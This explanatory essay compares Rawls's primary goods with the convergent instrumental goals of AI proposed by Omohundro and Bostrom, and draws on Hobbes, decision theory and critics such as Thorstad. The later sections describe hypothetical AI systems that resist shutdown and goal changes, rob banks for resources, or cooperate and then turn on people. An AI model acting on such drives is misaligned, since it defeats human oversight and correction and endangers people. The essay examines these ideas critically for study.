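# Rawls's primary goods and the convergent instrumental goals of AI: are they the same idea?

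## What does it mean for something to be useful whatever one's ends?

All-purpose means are things that help with a very wide range of ends. Money, health and freedom of movement are the usual examples. Suppose a stranger gets off a train in a town where nobody knows her. She may have come to open a bakery, to look for a lost brother or to join a convent, and the people on the platform cannot tell which. They can still guess, with fair confidence, that she will do better with some cash than with none, in good health than with a fever, and free to leave the station than locked in its waiting room. (The convent is the awkward case, since she may have to give the cash away at the door.)

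In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls described "primary goods", which he presumed any rational person would want whatever else they wanted, and he judged a society's justice partly by how it distributes them. Nearly forty years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and after him the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that some goals, now called convergent instrumental goals, are worth pursuing for agents with almost any final goals, so capable AI systems would probably pursue them too. Rawls wanted a fair basis for cooperation among people who disagree about how to live, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom were warning about how such AI systems might behave.

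### Ends and means

A final goal, or end, is something an agent (anything that acts on goals, whether a person or a machine) wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or means, is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example. Asked why it is good to help people in need, someone might answer that it is good for their needs to be satisfied. Asked why that is good, they might answer that it pleases those people. Eventually the only answer left is that something is just good, meaning that its value doesn't derive from anything else.

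That conversation is about what is good, not what somebody happens to want. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (2012) warns against a related mistake, confusing the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Only the distinction between ends and means matters for the stranger on the platform. For example, a miser's hoard is an end for the miser even if a moralist thinks it isn't good.

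A thing can also be both a means and good in itself. The encyclopedia reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of intrinsic goods, which includes health, freedom and power, all common examples of means. So if something is useful whatever one's ends, that is one reason to want it, but some people may also want it for itself.

It may seem odd that anyone could know an agent's means without knowing its ends. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) illustrates the puzzle with an umbrella. A person has an instrumental reason to open it only if it will keep them dry and they want to be dry. Reasons of this kind depend on goals, so if goals could be anything, nothing general seems to follow about what agents have reason to do.

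Sharadin's solution is an imaginary button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Everyone has a reason to press the button, and we can know this without knowing what they want. Real all-purpose means are weaker versions of it. A person can use energy to run a project, or sell the energy to buy whatever else the project needs. Health and freedom of movement are useful because they keep a person able to act. Tarsney (2025) applies this idea to AI in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, arguing that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still make some non-trivial predictions about its instrumental goals, provided the agent is minimally rational in its choice of means.

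Unlike the button, money is not useful for every goal. Sharadin mentions buying a stick of gum at the corner store, which a million dollars makes no more likely than one dollar does, and being middle-class, which a fortune would prevent. The gum case also shows that whether something is useful depends on the alternative. A million dollars is no more use to the gum-buyer than one dollar, though one dollar is more use than none. Sharadin thinks this holds quite generally, at least if helping a goal means making it more probable: an action helps only compared with another action that would make the goal less likely. If that is right, "money is useful whatever one's ends" is close to true when the alternative is having no money, and much less plausible when the alternative is having a moderate amount.

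### Hobbes on power

Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power in *Leviathan* (1651, Part I, chapter 10) as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The good is "apparent" because it need only seem good to the man himself, and Hobbes sets no limit on what it might be. The definition is therefore broad enough to cover Rawls's citizen with a plan of life and, if we don't restrict it to men, Bostrom's machine with a goal.

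Hobbes then divides powers into two kinds. Natural powers are outstanding faculties of body or mind, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, come from natural powers or luck and are "means and Instruments to acquire more". Power therefore tends to compound. Hobbes compares it to fame, which grows as it spreads, and to heavy bodies in motion, which go faster the further they have gone.

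Taken alone, Hobbes's definition makes the usefulness of power trivial. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, has this complaint about some modern definitions. If "power" just means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, then power is worth having by definition. Hobbes avoids this problem by listing particular things that give people power. His claim that riches are power is about the world, and it could be false. He thinks it is false of riches without generosity, which only make their owner a target for envy. He also says that nobility is power only in states that grant nobles privileges, and that a good general is highly valued in war but not in peace. Whether something is an all-purpose means therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the range of ends.

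In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that much of a person's power comes from other people. Having servants or friends is power, "for they are strengths united", and the greatest human power is that of a commonwealth, in which most people's powers are at the disposal of one will. In chapter 11 he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which he explains only partly by greed. Even someone content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more, and people who compete for riches or command under these conditions end up trying to subdue or kill each other. Hobbes therefore already draws both the cooperative and the alarming conclusions that later writers drew from all-purpose means.

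### A family of arguments

Sharadin collects several later arguments that rely on the same move. Immanuel Kant held that people have a duty to help others, at least sometimes. On a common reading, he argues that any agent with limited strength and intelligence will at some point need help, whatever its goals, and so has reason to want a world in which people help one another. In Rawls's version, people must choose principles of justice without knowing their own ends. They can still choose because they know they will want primary goods.

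Christine Korsgaard argues that every rational agent has reason to value its own capacity for having goals, and she tries to derive a commitment to morality from that. Mark Schroeder believes that all reasons for action are instrumental, which makes it hard to see how moral reasons could apply to everybody, since people want such different things. He replies that some actions might promote an agent's goals whatever those goals are. Epistemic instrumentalists face the same difficulty with belief. They think reasons for belief come from one's goals, yet a person with no interest in some truth still seems to have reason to believe what the evidence supports. They answer that following the evidence helps with almost any goal.

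Sharadin calls these arguments optimistic because each concludes that agents have reason to do something most people would approve of anyway. Bostrom starts from the same thought but concludes that the result could be catastrophic, since acquiring every resource within reach, including those humans need, may help with nearly any goal. According to Sharadin, the optimists had in mind humans with roughly human goals, whereas Bostrom allows an artificial agent to have any goals at all. Kant's argument also depends on agents sometimes needing help, so it would not apply to a machine capable enough never to need any.

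Sharadin's survey groups Rawls with Bostrom, but it is only a few paragraphs long and leads up to an attack on Bostrom's argument, so it cannot settle whether they share a concept or only a pattern of reasoning. The vocabulary used for both ideas, however, hints at a shared concept. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes Rawls's later definition of primary goods as "all-purpose means" for advancing a citizen's conception of the good, which is Rawls's term for a person's ordered set of final ends. Sharadin also calls energy and money "all-purpose means" when explaining Bostrom's reasoning, and Tarsney writes of an "all-purpose resource" such as money, energy or compute (the processing capacity that AI systems run on). *Artificial Persons* also contains an argument that AI systems could themselves benefit from primary goods. Rawls thought these goods benefit people by enabling them to pursue their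 ends, and that kind of benefit does not require feeling pleasure.

Every version of this idea makes it easy to slide from "this would help" to "they will go and get it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds this slide in Bostrom's statement of his thesis, which moves from saying that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals to saying that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A thing is useful relative to a single goal, and agents usually have several goals at once. Money is still useful in this example, but we cannot quickly infer from a thing's usefulness how people or machines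 will behave.

### Utility, options and unknown goals

Testing whether one definition covers both ideas requires some vocabulary from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A utility function describes an agent's final goals by giving every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to assign these numbers using a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, we can use the numbers to compare outcomes for one traveller, but not to tell whether Bangkok would mean as much to someone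 else.

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes it. People often fail to choose this way, according to the entry. Tarsney assumes that artificial agents do choose this way and calls the assumption substantive, but it concerns how an agent pursues its goals and doesn't restrict what those goals are.

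An agent's option set is everything it can bring about from its current situation. Since actions often have uncertain results, the set's members are in general probability distributions over outcomes, such as "Cardiff with probability 3/4, otherwise Amsterdam". Tarsney constructs the set by taking each complete plan the agent could follow through its future choices and working out the distribution that plan would produce. If the agent has been destroyed, its set has one member, which is whatever happens without the agent.

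Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's ends with a goal distribution, a probability distribution over the utility functions the agent might have. The distribution must not favour any outcome over another in advance, must not rule out any region of possible goals, and must give no weight to agents who are indifferent between all outcomes. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) similarly use such distributions to reason about AI systems when nobody knows exactly what goal they will have.

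In a small version of the stranger's case, someone wants to give her a free ticket but doesn't know how she ranks the three cities, so treats all six possible rankings as equally likely. One ticket is good for Amsterdam only, another for Amsterdam or Bangkok. The wider ticket cannot leave her worse off, since she can still go to Amsterdam, and it leaves her better off in the three rankings that place Bangkok above Amsterdam. The giver can be sure of this without knowing where she wants to go.

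Now suppose the choice is between the Amsterdam ticket and one that is good for either Bangkok or Cardiff. Neither option set contains the other. The two-city ticket suits her better in four of the six rankings, but in the other two she would miss Amsterdam, the city she most wants to see. The two-city ticket is therefore more useful for most ends, which is a weaker claim than being more useful for all of them, and even this depends on weighting the rankings equally. If nine in ten visitors that season are going to the Rijksmuseum, the Amsterdam ticket is the better present. Most real choices are like this one. Tarsney expects that an actual agent will rarely if ever face options where one contains the other, because almost every action rules out something that another would have left open.

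### The two questions

Rawls and the AI theorists were describing the same idea if a single definition, in terms of option sets and goal distributions, picks out both liberty and income for a citizen and self-preservation and computing power for a machine. Their shared phrase is weak evidence that such a definition exists, and the ticket example shows that much could depend on whose goals the distribution includes and how they are weighted.

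The other question is what to build. A designer who does not know what people want might tell an AI to increase their all-purpose means and leave the ends to them, much as the people on the platform would rather give the stranger cash than a bakery. But if Hobbes was right that power is the present means to future goods, the designer has told the AI to seek power. The AI might strengthen the people it serves or first gather resources of its own, and either way somebody else may end up with less.

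## What are primary goods, and why did Rawls say everyone wants them?

The people on the station platform had to guess what would help a stranger whose ends they did not know. Rawls imagines people who must choose the rules of the society they will live in without knowing even their own ends. He introduced primary goods to give them a basis for that choice.

### The original position

Rawls wanted principles of justice for the "basic structure" of society, his term for how its main institutions together assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. People who know their place in society tend to favour principles that suit them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) therefore imagines parties agreeing on the principles in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance". The parties know general facts about politics, economics and human psychology, but they do not know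 their own class, talents, generation or conception of the good, or whether they are cautious by temperament.

The veil prevents the parties from tailoring the principles to their own advantage or holding out for better terms, because none of them knows which terms would be better for them. Nobody has a reason to propose privileges for people exactly six feet tall, for example. Since the parties are equally rational and have the same information, the same arguments convince them all, and Rawls can treat the choice as that of one person picked at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties choose from a list of the major conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition.

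Each party wants the principles that will serve them best, but someone who doesn't know whether she will want to open a bakery or join a convent seems to have no basis for choosing. Rawls says in his preface that he developed the notion of primary goods because the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objections to a 1964–65 draft made a theory of the good seem necessary. He has the parties assume that they would prefer more of these goods to less.

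Suppose a party is comparing two societies that both guarantee freedom of religion. The poorest citizens have an income of 20,000 a year in the first and 15,000 in the second, and everyone else earns the same in both. She does not know her plan of life, so she cannot tell which society would suit it. But she knows that the first gives the poorest more to carry out their plans with, and that she may be one of them. If the richer society instead had a compulsory church, the comparison would be harder, because she would need a way to weigh income against religious freedom.

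The parties care only about their own totals. Rawls assumes that they take no interest in one another's interests, and he also makes the less common assumption that they feel no envy. He compares them to players who want as many points as possible, however many the others get. He warns readers not to mistake this for a description of citizens in a just society, who have a sense of justice and know who they are.

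### The list

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes primary goods as things that "every rational man is presumed to want". He says they normally have a use whatever a person's plan of life, and that people with more of them can generally count on more success in carrying out their intentions, whatever those are. Rawls qualifies both claims, with "normally" and "generally", but in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* the philosopher Adrian Piper describes primary goods as resources that one "necessarily wants to maximize" to achieve any other goals.

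The social primary goods are those that a society's main institutions distribute. In the first edition they were "rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth". There are also natural primary goods, such as health and vigour, intelligence and imagination. Institutions affect these too, but have less direct control over them. A parliament cannot give everyone a good memory, for example. Rawls therefore compares people's situations by their social primary goods alone.

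The revised edition dropped "powers" from this short list. A fuller list from 1982 includes the powers and prerogatives that go with offices and positions of responsibility, such as those of a judge or a manager. This idea of power is much narrower than that of Hobbes, who also counted wealth and friends as forms of power.

Rawls postpones self-respect until late in the book, although he thinks it may be the most important primary good. Piper explains it as a sense of one's own value, a conviction that one's goals are worth pursuing and a realistic confidence in one's ability to achieve them. A government cannot distribute self-respect directly, but a society that gives priority to its citizens' freedom to pursue their own goals in effect tells them that those goals are worth pursuing. Rawls later lists only the "social bases" of self-respect as a primary good.

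Rawls's two principles of justice govern how these goods are distributed. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience, the vote, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last condition is called the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so a society may not take away citizens' basic liberties in exchange for higher incomes. Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their index of primary goods, a single measure that combines a person's shares of the different goods. As a rough practical test, he suggests counting everyone with less than half the median income and wealth as least advantaged.

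### The thin theory of the good

Rawls needs some account of what is good for people to explain why the parties want certain goods. But he holds that the right is prior to the good, so in his full theory something is good only if it fits into a way of life that the principles of justice permit. If he used that theory to derive the principles, he would be arguing in a circle. So he begins with a "thin theory" of the good, which contains only what he needs to explain why the parties prefer more primary goods to fewer.

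Rawls builds his definition of good from ordinary objects. A good watch has the properties it is rational to want in a watch, such as keeping accurate time and not being too heavy. A watch is good for a particular person if it has the properties it is rational for that person to want, given their circumstances, abilities and plan of life. Finally, Rawls requires that the plan itself be rational. Roughly, a person's rational plan is the one they would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each alternative. Rawls calls this "deliberative rationality" and adapts the idea from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Something is a human good if it is rational for people generally to want it, given rational plans, and Rawls wants to show that liberty, opportunity and a sense of one's own worth all meet this condition.

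Rawls's theory of the good is thin in that it doesn't say whether running a bakery is a better life than joining a convent. Rawls also means it to be uncontroversial. He traces it to Aristotle, finds something like it in Kant and Sidgwick, and says utilitarians do not dispute it.

However, this thin theory cannot produce the list of primary goods alone. Rawls calls his definition of the good "purely formal" and admits that nobody could work out from it what ends people are likely to have. He therefore adds general facts about human needs and abilities, how people develop, and how much they depend on one another. So the claim that income helps with nearly every plan of life is partly empirical, like Hobbes's claim that riches are power, and would be false of creatures who lived on sunlight and never traded.

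### Why compare people by their means?

To maximise total satisfaction, a utilitarian has to add up the satisfactions of different people. This requires a numerical scale for each person and a way of matching the scales, which the Cardiff traveller's utilities could not provide. The difference principle requires less, because once we know who is worst off, we need only ask whether a change would make their position better or worse, not by how much. Primary goods also make the comparison public. Anyone can look up whether the law protects freedom of conscience, and income, though not easy to measure, can be measured without examining anyone's state of mind.

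Rawls does not rest his case on these difficulties of measurement. In the first edition, he says that scepticism about comparing people's well-being often depends on questionable views, such as that nobody can know how intense another person's pleasure is. He thinks the argument over measurement obscures the more basic question of whether society should maximise happiness at all.

Rawls also considers the objection that we should compare the satisfaction people can expect, since they become happy by carrying out their plans, not by having the means to do so. He replies that his theory "does not look behind the use" that people make of their rights and opportunities. Citizens with different conceptions of the good will not agree on how to estimate happiness, let alone on which plans are intrinsically worth more, but they might agree to compare their situations by things they all need.

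In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay he wrote for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Rawls considers people with expensive tastes, using an example he credits to the economist Kenneth Arrow. One person is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls accepts that equal incomes would not satisfy them equally, but he doesn't think the second person is owed more. He argues that saying so would treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires", when they have some part in forming their tastes and can revise them. The person with cheaper tastes has presumably adjusted them to a realistic income, and it would be unfair to give that person less so that the other need not adjust. He compares this to religious toleration, where the strength of someone's hostility to another faith gives them no claim to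 have that faith suppressed.

This answer is reasonable when applied to a taste for wine, but much weaker when applied to the need for a wheelchair. Rawls sets special medical needs aside by assuming that everyone's physical and psychological capacities fall within a normal range, and he concedes that such needs may require a different or more comprehensive notion. Amartya Sen made this gap the centre of his objection to primary goods. Rawls also restricts the measure to questions about the justice of basic institutions. He does not want an index of primary goods to replace a friend's judgement about which birthday present will please, or a doctor's judgement about what a patient needs to recover.

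### The ascetic and the socialist

Rawls knew that not everyone wants to be richer. He remarks that when the veil of ignorance lifts, some people may find that "for religious or other reasons" they do not want more primary goods. He argues that it is still rational for the parties to ask for a larger share, because nobody will force them to accept it. A monk, for example, can renounce an income he doesn't want, but he would need one to build a monastery. The reasoning is the same as for the two-city ticket that included Amsterdam, which could not leave its holder worse off.

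In the first edition, Rawls adds "nor does a person suffer from a greater liberty". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that when everyone receives a liberty, a person may lose more from other people's use of it than they gain from their own. Rawls's remark is missing from the revised edition.

Adina Schwartz made a similar point about wealth in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). As Piper summarises the argument in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, parties who prefer more primary goods to less would help to create a society based on a preference for more wealth. Someone who then discovered that she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable. Being free to refuse her own share would not help, because she objects to living in a society where everyone is trying to get richer.

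Thomas Nagel generalised the complaint in a review of Rawls's book the same year, arguing that the concept of primary goods is biased towards individualistic plans and against conceptions of the good that depend on how people are related to one another. My own rights and money will help me to collect stamps or start a business. They help less if I want to live in a village where everybody shares a faith, because that depends on what the other villagers believe. Even if primary goods are of some use for every plan, they are not equally useful for all of them, and parties who choose by primary goods may be committing themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

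Piper thinks these critics all misread the original position by treating the parties as real, mature people who will later live in the society they chose, remembering the choice and perhaps regretting it. Rawls calls the parties "theoretically defined individuals" and says their motives do not directly determine the motives of citizens. If so, the parties' desire for primary goods is not evidence that a just society would be acquisitive.

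This is a fair reply to part of Schwartz's argument, but I doubt that it disposes of Nagel's.

Institutions can make a way of life harder to sustain even if nobody living under them is greedy. Rawls himself writes that the choice of a conception of justice has "deep effects" on the aims a society encourages.

Rawls has a better answer for the socialist on ownership. In the preface to the revised edition, he leaves open whether private property with widely spread capital or a liberal form of socialism would best realise his two principles, and he denies any natural right to own the means of production. A socialist who wants public ownership of industry can therefore accept the principles, though one who thinks affluence itself corrupts people can still object.

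Rawls answered the charge of bias in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He accepted that in a just society some conceptions of the good would attract fewer followers than others, and some would die out. He denied that this was unfair, as long as people were free to adopt and pursue their conceptions under just conditions, and he doubted that anyone should regret the loss of a way of life that could not survive equal liberty and mutual toleration. This reply depends on the background conditions being fair, which is a moral claim rather than a claim about what rational people want. It no longer requires primary goods to be equally useful to everyone.

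### From what people want to what citizens need

Rawls revised *A Theory of Justice* in early 1975 for a German translation, and English readers received the changes in the 1999 edition. Several of them weaken or redirect his original claim that everyone wants primary goods. The revised edition omits the sentence "whatever one's system of ends, primary goods are necessary means". The parties in the original position now assume that they "normally prefer" more primary goods, rather than that they "would prefer" more. Rawls also now proposes comparing people by things they all normally need to carry out their plans, instead of things "they all prefer more of".

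In the later preface, Rawls criticises the book for leaving it unclear whether something is a primary good solely because of the facts of human psychology, or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He settled on the ideal. It is central to the 1982 essay and to the Dewey Lectures, published as *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (Rawls, 1980), in which he set out to clarify the Kantian roots of his theory. Under this ideal, persons have two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice, which enables them to honour fair terms of cooperation, and the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Their highest-order interests are in developing and exercising these powers, and those interests take precedence over whatever particular ends they have at the time.

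"Social Unity and Primary Goods", in Sen and Williams, contains the fuller list, with a reason for each item.

| Primary good | Why citizens need it |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience | To develop and exercise both moral powers |
| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation, with diverse opportunities | To pursue their ends, and to change them if they wish |
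| Powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility | To give scope to their social and self-governing capacities |
| Income and wealth | To achieve a wide range of ends, whatever those happen to be |
| Social bases of self-respect | To have a lively sense of their own worth and pursue their ends with confidence |

For a woman who has joined a convent and is certain she will never leave, the freedom to take up another occupation does little to advance her current ends, so on the original argument it is hard to see why she should want it. On the revised argument, she needs that freedom because she is a citizen with the power to change her mind about how to live, whether or not she ever does.

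Rawls also rules out finding the primary goods by a survey. He says that even a comprehensive study of human history might turn up few or no final ends that people have in common, and any it found might be useless for a conception of justice. He adds that a society should not try to help everyone advance their ends whatever they are, since some people may want to oppress others for its own sake. The primary goods need only serve a sufficiently wide range of ends compatible with justice.

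Rawls kept this account in his next book, *Political Liberalism* (1993), but presented it differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that he was now addressing a society whose citizens will always disagree, reasonably, about religion and philosophy. A theory that required them all to become Kantians would not work in such a society. He therefore offered the two moral powers as a political conception of people as citizens, which believers and unbelievers could both accept for public purposes without adopting it as their whole philosophy of life.

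### Gains and losses

After the revision, an ascetic's indifference to money or the vote is no longer evidence against the list of primary goods, because someone can need a thing without wanting it, as a patient may need a medicine he hates. Rawls himself says that citizens' needs depend on their being citizens, just as patients' needs depend on their being patients.

It also gives Rawls a better argument for putting liberty first. If freedom of conscience were valuable only as a means to whatever people happen to want, a large enough income might make up for losing it, at least for people with little interest in religion. But if people need that freedom to form and revise their ends at all, money is a poor substitute. Rawls says the order of his principles reflects the order of these interests.

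Rawls's later account of primary goods no longer rests on the claim that made them so attractive, which is that almost anyone who has ends can see the point of having the means to pursue them. In the first edition, he had declined to assume that the parties were benevolent, partly because he wanted to base his theory on "weak stipulations". The later account relies on an ideal of the person in which the power to revise one's ends is among the most important things about them. Far fewer people may accept that ideal. A devout parent, for example, might see this power as a constant temptation to abandon the faith. By 1982 Rawls acknowledged that the use of primary goods depends on people accepting the ideal at least implicitly, because otherwise they would be less willing to take responsibility for the cost of their ends.

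The revised definition is also limited to free and equal citizens who are normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life, whereas the original covered anyone, or anything, with a rational plan.

Rawls's appeal to the two moral powers only half answers Schwartz's socialist. She can agree that she needs an income as a citizen, but this doesn't explain why a larger income is always better. Need usually suggests that there is such a thing as enough, whereas the difference principle, in the simple form Rawls uses in the 1982 essay, still directs society to make the income and wealth of the least advantaged as great as possible. To explain why more is better, Rawls still relies on his original argument that money has an exchange value and so helps people achieve a wide range of ends, whatever they happen to be.

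## Which goals did Omohundro and Bostrom say most agents would pursue?

Rawls's argument that money helps with a wide range of ends does not depend on the ends being human. A machine that had goals and could spend money would have the same reason to want it, which can be alarming even if the machine's only goal is to play chess.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with harmless goals could still do a lot of harm. The paper, which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, describes several "drives" that he expected to find in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference lecture, illustrates the drives with a chess-playing robot.

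More efficient algorithms would make the robot play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But a rewrite that subtly changed its goals would make every later game go worse by its present standards. The robot therefore has to work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything. Omohundro expects it to end up with an explicit utility function, because an agent whose preferences don't fit one can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and never be better off. Competitors exploit some mistakes like this, which pushes people and companies to correct them. A machine that can inspect itself also has a reason to look for the mistakes that competitors don't exploit.

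The robot would also resist having its utility function changed to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It tries to stop people unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that it would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. He compares the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

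In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduces each drive to a conditional. For example, if you want to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources. Whether they would help depends on the facts, and they might not. He also describes exceptions to the drive to protect one's goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might let the victors rewrite some of its goals if they would otherwise destroy it. He thinks designers can also counteract the drives by giving machines cooperative goals, backed up by laws and enforcement.

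### Could a very intelligent machine care only about chess?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and he treats intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. A machine clever enough to rob banks could therefore still care only about chess. Bostrom's example is an extremely intelligent agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

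Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition leaves open whether an agent with absurd goals is fully rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference was irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning, for example at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

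The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If he is right, a machine could learn any number of facts without coming to care about anything new. But the thesis doesn't depend on his view. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be very good at planning and still be unable to understand those facts.

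All this concerns which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom says we may be able to predict an AI's goals if its designers are competent, or if they copied it from a human brain. His third method is to predict an AI's instrumental goals while knowing almost nothing about its final ones.

### Five convergent goals

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things would make a wide range of final goals more likely to succeed in a wide range of situations. He credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, although filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. Bostrom lists five of these instrumental goals and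 allows exceptions to all of them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists in the future can keep working towards its goal | Copies of the agent would carry on its work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | An agent will do more for its present goals later if it still has them | Visibly adopting a new goal, such as keeping promises, would win the trust of others |
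| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | The agent has reliable advisers, or learning costs more than it is worth |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more of what the agent values from the same inputs | The technology is too expensive to develop, or might threaten the agent's own stability |
| Resource acquisition | With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal | The agent cannot use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

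Bostrom regards goal-content integrity as more basic than survival, at least for software. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy still has its goals. Rawls, by contrast, came to think that people need the freedom to change their ends. Cognitive enhancement has the most exceptions. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. What counts as better technology also depends on whose goals are in question. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms, for example, may have had good instrumental reasons to do so.

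Most of the danger comes from resource acquisition. People often accumulate wealth to impress one another, but Bostrom thinks we shouldn't expect a machine without that motive to stop at a modest amount, because it could always use more matter and energy for extra computers, backups and defences. It could get them with little effort by launching one spacecraft able to build copies of itself. In a footnote, he imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check helps much less than the one before, but the agent never has a reason to stop if it can get resources without giving anything up and has no better use for them.

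Bostrom adds that an agent with expensive technology or strong competitors may not find expansion worthwhile. He admits that nobody fully understands how several superintelligent agents would behave towards one another. He concludes that we cannot rely on an AI's instrumental goals to make it safe. For example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi may cooperate with people while this produces the most digits, then turn against them when it no longer does.

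### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad finds three claims in this argument. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the third implies that power-seeking AI is a threat to human existence.

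Thorstad illustrates the difference between the claims with his own behavior. He pursues money by working for a monthly salary, but he refuses to rob a bank because he won't pursue money regardless of the harm to others. Very few people try to take over the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail and partly because most of them find the idea unappealing.

The chess robot has only one goal, so it has no other goal to stop it from robbing a bank when that would improve its chess. This is also why Omohundro's remedy of adding cooperative goals makes sense. But Thorstad's other goals protect the bank because of their content, not their number. Adding a second goal such as winning at checkers would not make the robot safer.

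Some philosophers argue for the catastrophic claim on the grounds that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning roughly that they will have goals people don't want. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that nothing can outweigh it.

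The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested how this might happen. An AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone on Earth tumours so that it could test its drugs on them. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which refused to give people tumours and explained why it would be wrong. This is some evidence that language models don't take such orders literally, though a model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what it will do when it can act.

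### An agent with random desires

If we assume nothing about an agent's goals, can we still predict which instrumental goals it will pursue? Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Each complete way the world might turn out has a number that represents how well it would satisfy her desires, and we draw the numbers at random. The draw has to meet three conditions:

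- We expect her to like every world equally.
- Her liking for a world is as likely to be above this average by any given amount as below it by the same amount.
- Learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about the others.

Gallow then gives Sia a decision to make and asks which option has the highest expected utility for her.

Given any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, however useful one of them looks to us. So we cannot say that she will probably choose a fortune over a walk in the park. But when she has three or more options, some are more likely than others to be her favourite.

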